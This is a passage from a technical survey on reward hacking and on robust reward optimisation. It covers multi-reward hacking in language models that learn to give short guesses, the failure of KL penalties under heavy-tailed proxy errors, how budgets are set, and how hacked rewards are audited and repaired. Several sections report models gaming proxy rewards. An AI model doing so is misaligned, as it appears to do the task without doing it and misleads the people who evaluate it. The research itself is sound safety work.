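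### Scoring without a gold reward model

In mathematics and programming, experimenters can check answers directly. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on two rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short response. When they added the two together, the models often learned to give a short guess without solving the problem. For Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, the chance that at least one of four attempts was correct was 0.220 with the added rewards and 0.581 when only correct answers could earn the reward for brevity. Responses from the latter model were still 44% shorter than those from a model trained on correctness alone.

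It is useful to compare this rule, which doesn't maximise a worst case, with one that does. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1.

| Response | Sum | Minimum | Brevity counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Taking the minimum also removes the incentive to guess. But it gives a correct long answer no more credit than a wrong one, so a model that can solve a problem only with a long answer would learn nothing from solving it. The third rule avoids this because, unlike the minimum, it takes into account which reward matters more. Li, Woo and colleagues chose the more important reward automatically, by training briefly on each reward separately and picking the one that changed the policy least.

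Singha reports that discounting rewards when value estimates or annotators disagree reduced incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The tests used grid worlds and simulated robots with simulated annotators. These annotators were designed to disagree, so the tests provide little evidence about mistakes that real annotators share.

For tasks without a checker, a second judge can at least use the same scale as the first. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains language models on written grading criteria that a judge model marks as met or not met. A stronger judge from a different model family marks the same criteria, and the paper counts how often the training judge accepts a criterion that the stronger one rejects. This measure is easier to interpret than the gap in Wang and colleagues' table, where the proxy and the gold model have unrelated scales. Doubling all the proxy's scores would widen that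 gap without any change in behaviour. *Rubric Dropout* stresses that its stronger judge "is not ground truth".

### When pessimism costs true reward and when it saves it

Pessimism helped most where the proxy left out a harm that the agent could easily cause. In the pandemic task, max-min's true reward was 1.0 above the reference policy's, while ORPO's was 0.8 below it. Where the proxy was a good guide under ORPO's lighter penalty, pessimism reduced the gain. Max-min kept 75% of ORPO's improvement over the reference policy in traffic, 73% in tomato watering and 65% in RLHF. The proxy reward does not distinguish the two situations, since ORPO raised it in both traffic and the pandemic task.

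It is uncertain how much true reward a robust policy loses, because of how Liu and colleagues tuned the methods. ORPO's advantage depends partly on a penalty chosen using the true reward, and a designer who followed ORPO's theory in tomato watering would have done far worse than with max-min. Max-min's worst results came from settings at which training failed, so they are not a fair measure of this loss. The low score for worst-case value in Wang and colleagues' test isn't a fair measure either, since that policy doesn't appear to have been especially cautious.

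A single hidden reward per task is also a weak test of a method meant for many possible rewards. The method gives up some reward in ordinary cases to avoid disasters in rare ones, so it should often score worse when the experimenter picks one plausible reward. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often disasters would occur. Testing on rewards drawn from the uncertainty set gives more cases, but assumes the set is right.

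The experiments on language models cover only part of the problem they address. In Wang and colleagues' main test, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold model supplied the labels, so there were no annotator mistakes. No human scored the final policies in the comparisons by Liu, Wang and their colleagues. If a gold model shares a fault with the proxy, such as a preference for longer answers, a policy that exploits the fault will appear to improve on both.

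## Choosing the budget and what the guarantee means for safety

Robust training gives a designer a policy and a level of true reward that the policy should reach. The designer can rely on that level only if four things hold:

- the true reward lies in the uncertainty set;
- the program has calculated the worst case correctly;
- training has found a policy close to the best one for the worst case;
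- the guaranteed level is good enough for the intended use.

Whether the true reward lies in the set depends mainly on the budget, but the other three conditions can fail even when the budget is perfect. For example, in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu and colleagues calculate the worst case from a discriminator's estimate of how far the policy has moved. If the discriminator misses some unfamiliar behaviour, their estimate of the worst case is too optimistic.

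A guarantee remains valid after poor training, since every policy has a worst-case value, but it can be useless. Liu and colleagues' max-min policies had negative worst-case scores in every task. Copying the reference policy would have guaranteed an improvement of 0, so training stopped short of the optimum each time. Their convergence theorem allows this because it shows only that the gradient becomes small, which can also happen at a poor policy. One term in its error bound also grows with the square of $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest occupancy of any pair that the reference policy visits, so a $\rho$ of one in a million contributes a factor of a trillion.

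The designer may also struggle to judge whether the guaranteed level is good enough. Liu and colleagues' theorem gives the improvement in standard deviations of the true reward, and the designer doesn't know how large one standard deviation is. In the traffic task, half a standard deviation could mean seconds of commuting time or many minutes.

### Budgets that are too small or too large

In the three-action example with an $L_1$ budget of 0.5, the even split between A and B guaranteed 0.65 but earned only 0.4 when A was really worth 0. Setting the budget correctly at 1.0 would have produced the same policy, because the even split is best for both budgets, so the smaller budget only gave the designer false confidence. With a budget below 0.2, the agent would always have taken A and earned nothing.

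The set determines how quickly a guarantee fails. Here, each unit of error beyond the budget reduces the even split's reward by at most half a unit. A $q$-quantilizer can lose $1/q$ units for each unit by which the average hidden cost exceeds its budget. With $q=0.01$, underestimating that average by 0.01 can lead to a loss of one unit.

A budget that is too large wastes whatever the proxy gets right. At an $L_1$ budget of 2, the policy with the best worst-case value takes A, B and C equally often and guarantees a reward of only 0. If the proxy is correct, it earns 0.67, when always taking A would earn 1.0. Minimising worst-case regret leads to the same place more slowly. Wang and colleagues show that once the budget $\delta$ is large enough for every response to receive some probability, the policy is

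$$\pi_i=\frac1n+\frac{\tilde R_i-\bar R}{\delta},$$

where $\bar R$ is the average proxy reward of the $n$ responses. At $\delta=5$ this gives 40% A, 36% B and 24% C.

For a language model, a uniform policy would produce random strings of tokens, though there are so many possible strings that only an enormous budget would lead to this policy. KL and chi-squared penalties instead push the policy back towards the reference policy, which at least writes sensible text. A designer who expects to overestimate the budget should therefore care which policy the method falls back on.

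### Ways of setting the budget

The available methods differ in how much they require the designer to know about the true reward.

| Method | What the designer must know |
|---|---|
| Search for the best worst-case score | Nothing |
| Estimate the correlation from a labelled sample | The true reward of some state-action pairs |
| Compare the proxy with a gold reward model | A more accurate reward model on the same scale |
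| Increase the budget with KL divergence | How large the errors are under the initial policy |
| Choose a statistical confidence level | That the assumed model of the data is right |

Liu and colleagues used a search to choose values of the correlation $r$, which ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in the glucose task. Because the search uses no information about the true reward, it can't show that the proxy is that reliable. It also tends to favour a high $r$, which gives the adversary less freedom and so makes the same policy look safer. In tomato watering, six of the eight other settings scored better than the chosen policy, including $r=0.2$, with −0.72 against −1.37. The $r=0.2$ policy spent about 200 times as much time as the chosen one on state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, which may be why they didn't choose it.

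They also suggest starting with a moderate $r$ of about 0.3 or 0.4, based on the traffic and tomato tasks. This advice would have worked badly in the other two simulators where they tried every setting. In the pandemic task, policies trained at those values earned a true reward of about −19, compared with −12 for the reference policy. In the glucose task they earned about −118,000 and −114,000, compared with −80,000.

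A designer who can obtain true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour can estimate $r$ directly. Liu and colleagues propose Fisher's transformation, which turns the sample correlation $\hat r$ into

$$z=\frac12\log\frac{1+\hat r}{1-\hat r}.$$

For $n$ independent observations from a roughly normal distribution, $z$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. If $\hat r=0.6$, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.71 with 100 observations, and from 0.56 to 0.64 with 1,000. A cautious designer would use the lower end. But successive steps of one episode are not independent, so the real interval is wider.

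Rare disasters are a more serious problem for this estimate. Suppose the proxy is perfect except at one state-action pair, which the reference policy visits once in a million steps and where the true reward is 1,000 standard deviations lower than the proxy. That pair reduces the true correlation from 1 to about 0.71. A sample of 10,000 pairs has only a 1% chance of containing it, so the designer will almost always estimate a perfect correlation.

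If $r$ remains uncertain, Liu and colleagues suggest, as future work, minimising regret over its possible values. The designer would measure how far each policy's worst-case value falls below the best achievable at each $r$, then pick the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the three-action example, this regret would be zero if $r$ were known to be below about 0.97, because the policy with 57% A and 43% B is best for every $r$ in that range.

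Wang and colleagues calibrate their budget on a pilot sample. The initial policy generates answers to a small set of prompts, the proxy and a stronger gold reward model score the answers, and the total difference between the scores for each prompt gives the starting budget. This calibration measures errors on the initial policy's answers, but optimisation steers the policy towards errors on other answers. The calibration also does not measure the gold model's mistakes.

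To allow for errors that grow during training, they increase the budget in proportion to the KL divergence from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality gives a reason for this. If $h(y)$ is the absolute error in the proxy reward of response $y$, then for every $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]\ \le\ \frac1\lambda\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big).$$

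The designer can measure the KL divergence but not the logarithmic term. Wang and colleagues treat that term as a constant because it doesn't change with the policy, but its size still matters. Suppose the initial policy takes A, B and C equally often, the proxy overrates A by 0.5, and $\lambda=5$. For a policy that always takes A, the KL term contributes 0.22 and the unknown term contributes 0.31. A budget based on KL alone would be less than half the actual error of 0.5.

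Using a confidence level to set the budget gives it a precise meaning, but only for estimation error. With 10,000 comparisons between A and B, a 95% interval for the difference in their scores runs from about 0.16 to 0.24. If annotators have overlooked a mistake in A and A's true reward is 0.5, the correct difference is −0.3. Raising the confidence level to 99.9% would increase the interval's total width by less than 0.06, so it would still exclude −0.3.

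### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Of the methods in common use, the KL penalty is the closest to worst-case reward training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as the most popular form of regularisation, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested explicit worst-case training using simulators and small language models. It is unclear whether any developer trains a deployed model that way.

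Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL limit can fail completely if the proxy's errors have heavy tails. A distribution has a heavy right tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0.$$

For any such distribution of proxy rewards with a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Such a policy almost always behaves normally but very occasionally gives a response with an extreme proxy reward.

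For example, suppose the reference policy's responses have a proxy reward above $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, for $x\ge1$, and a new policy's responses have a proxy reward above a threshold $t$ with probability $10/t$.

| Threshold $t$ | How often the policy exceeds it | Gain in average proxy reward | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

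Raising the threshold cuts the KL divergence to almost nothing without reducing the gain. If the probability of exceeding $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold. The high scores don't bring any true reward. If the true reward has light tails, its average must return to the reference policy's as the KL divergence approaches zero.

The worst-case reading of the KL penalty also fails when the overestimates $\Delta$ are heavy-tailed. That reading requires the average of $e^{\beta\Delta}$ to be at most 1, but with heavy tails the average is infinite for every positive $\beta$, so no penalty weight puts the true reward in the set.

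These theorems show that harmful policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the example, the reference policy gives a response scoring above 1,000 only once in a billion samples, so training might never encounter one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and they consider failure more likely when developers hold KL at a fixed target. The agent can then raise its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and neglecting the quality of everything else. A language model with a limited response length also has finitely many responses, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The theory still applies if a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over the range that matters.

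Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one called Starling with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random sequences. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. These tests measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors, and the search could not cover all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

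Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and both it and the error are light-tailed and independent of each other. This seems to conflict with the experiments of Gao and colleagues, in which the gold score eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because errors depend on the true reward.

Their own example shows how much independence matters. Suppose true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for responses with a true reward outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range it has a normal error with standard deviation 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. But very high scores come almost entirely from the mediocre responses, because only those have errors. As selection gets stronger, the average true reward therefore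 approaches 1 and stays there, instead of continuing to rise. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection favours the best of the mediocre responses.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependent errors further. If true reward and error are jointly normal, and true reward varies more than the error, stronger selection keeps raising true reward whatever their correlation. In their heavy-tailed example, however, large errors tend to occur on responses with low true reward, and average true reward falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, as selection gets stronger. Optimisation with dependent errors can therefore leave true reward below its starting level, whereas Kwa and colleagues describe a return to that level. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly finds that optimisation becomes first useless and then harmful as the error's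 tail grows heavier relative to the true reward's.

One remedy is a different penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence, which for an order $\alpha>1$ is

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac1{\alpha-1}\log\sum_x P(x)^\alpha\,Q(x)^{1-\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=2$ the Rényi divergence equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$. This helps because chi-squared rises as the exploit gets rarer and more extreme, as the table above shows. They prove that a cap on the Rényi divergence limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of exceeding $t$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$, with $\theta$ possibly below 1. In their experiments, Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did. They had to create the heavy tails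 artificially, because common open reward models appear to have light ones.

Developers can also bound the reward itself. Kwa and colleagues note that this can introduce a new error if the true reward is heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. Xu and colleagues instead train the reward model to be pessimistic. They found that adding a KL penalty then made the policy worse, although it helped a lot with an ordinary reward model.

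*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers limiting the agent's capabilities. It proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximising a proxy unless people supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want. With less capable agents, even a proxy based on little information can improve on present performance.

### Harms that a budget does not limit

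A budget measured from a reference policy mainly limits the harm from departing from that policy, and leaves its existing faults in place. *When to use quantilization* justifies the limit on hidden costs by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. Annotators who regularly overlook errors in fluent answers violate this assumption. If the reference policy already makes such errors, a guarantee that the new policy improves on it is weak evidence that the new policy's answers are correct.

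A harmful reference policy makes the guarantee weaker still. Suppose the reference policy is a language model that gives dangerous advice in 5% of its answers to some kind of question, and the proxy doesn't penalise that advice. A quantilizer with $q=1/2$ may then give it up to 10% of the time and still satisfy its bound, so a designer has to check the reference policy separately before using it as a standard.

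A low average harm can also include rare disasters. Suppose ordinary answers are worth between 0 and 1, but one answer in a million causes a hidden harm of 10,000. The average hidden harm is only 0.01. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ could make the harmful answers ten times as common, which would raise the average to 0.1. If the model gives 100 million answers a day, that would mean 1,000 disasters a day instead of 100.

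Robust reward learning optimises against the worst-case reward function, not the worst-case outcome. For each reward function, the guarantee still averages over outcomes. If A is worth 0.5, the even split between A and B earns its guaranteed 0.65 on average, but half of its episodes earn only 0.5. Conditional value at risk over reward functions has the same limitation. Preventing particular outcomes would require limiting their probability directly.

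### Auditing and repairing the reward

The adversary's reward function can help a designer find what is wrong with a proxy. In the pandemic task, Liu and colleagues asked which weighting of the features would be worst for the ORPO policy, which had incurred the political cost that the proxy omitted. When political cost was among the available features, the adversary gave it a weight of 0.95. When only the proxy's own features were available, the adversary put most of the weight on the level of restrictions. The method therefore identified the problem only after someone had thought to include the missing feature.

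The weights are also easy to misread. For the max-min policy, the weight on political cost was zero because that policy never incurred any, so the weight doesn't measure how much people care about political cost. In the traffic task, acceleration had the largest weight during training, and the weight on the distance between cars fell close to zero. But in the final evaluation of the same method, distance had a weight of 0.76 and acceleration 0.07. The two sets of weights may be on different scales, because training transforms the features.

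An audit of the KL adversary would reveal even less. When the policy is optimal under the penalty, the adversary's cuts leave all actions equally good, so each cut equals the proxy reward minus a constant for that prompt.

That equality can still help an auditor who has no access to the proxy. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use it to reconstruct the reward behind a trained language model. They train a network to pick out the trained model's response from a group of responses by the original model, and the network's scores recover the reward up to a constant for each prompt. They then break the scores into simpler features and flag those that contribute unusually strongly to known examples of reward hacking. The reconstructed rewards correlated at 0.89 or higher with the rewards they were meant to match, and the flagged features identified hacked responses with over 90% precision.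 Retraining without these features reduced hacking and kept the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level. The method needs examples of each kind of hacking, so it is less suited to finding new kinds.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the proxy instead of guarding against its errors. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), trains an agent on the proxy and asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. It then learns a correction $g$ to add to the proxy, retrains the agent and repeats the process. The correction minimises

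$$L_{\text{pref}}(\tilde R+g)+\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big],$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two courses of behaviour in a comparison. The $L_{\text{pref}}$ term is the usual loss for fitting people's choices. The $\lambda_1$ term discourages changes where the proxy already agrees with people. Where it disagrees, the $\lambda_2$ term discourages changes to the behaviour that people preferred, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the other one.

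Suppose A is really worth 0, so people usually prefer B to A although the proxy ranks A higher. Either raising B's reward or lowering A's could fit their choices. PBRR lowers A's, which suits proxies that are too optimistic. It reduces both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ over time, so it can still learn the right reward if the proxy has other kinds of errors.

On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, PBRR matched or beat every alternative that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried, and it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The researchers simulated the preferences from the true reward using the Bradley-Terry formula, so the tests contained no mistakes that all annotators miss.

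Unlike a robust method, PBRR doesn't require the designer to guess how wrong the proxy is. But it relies on people recognising bad behaviour, and the agent has to behave badly before they can correct it. That is acceptable in a simulator but may not be in a hospital or on a road, where a designer might keep a robust penalty in place while collecting the comparisons.
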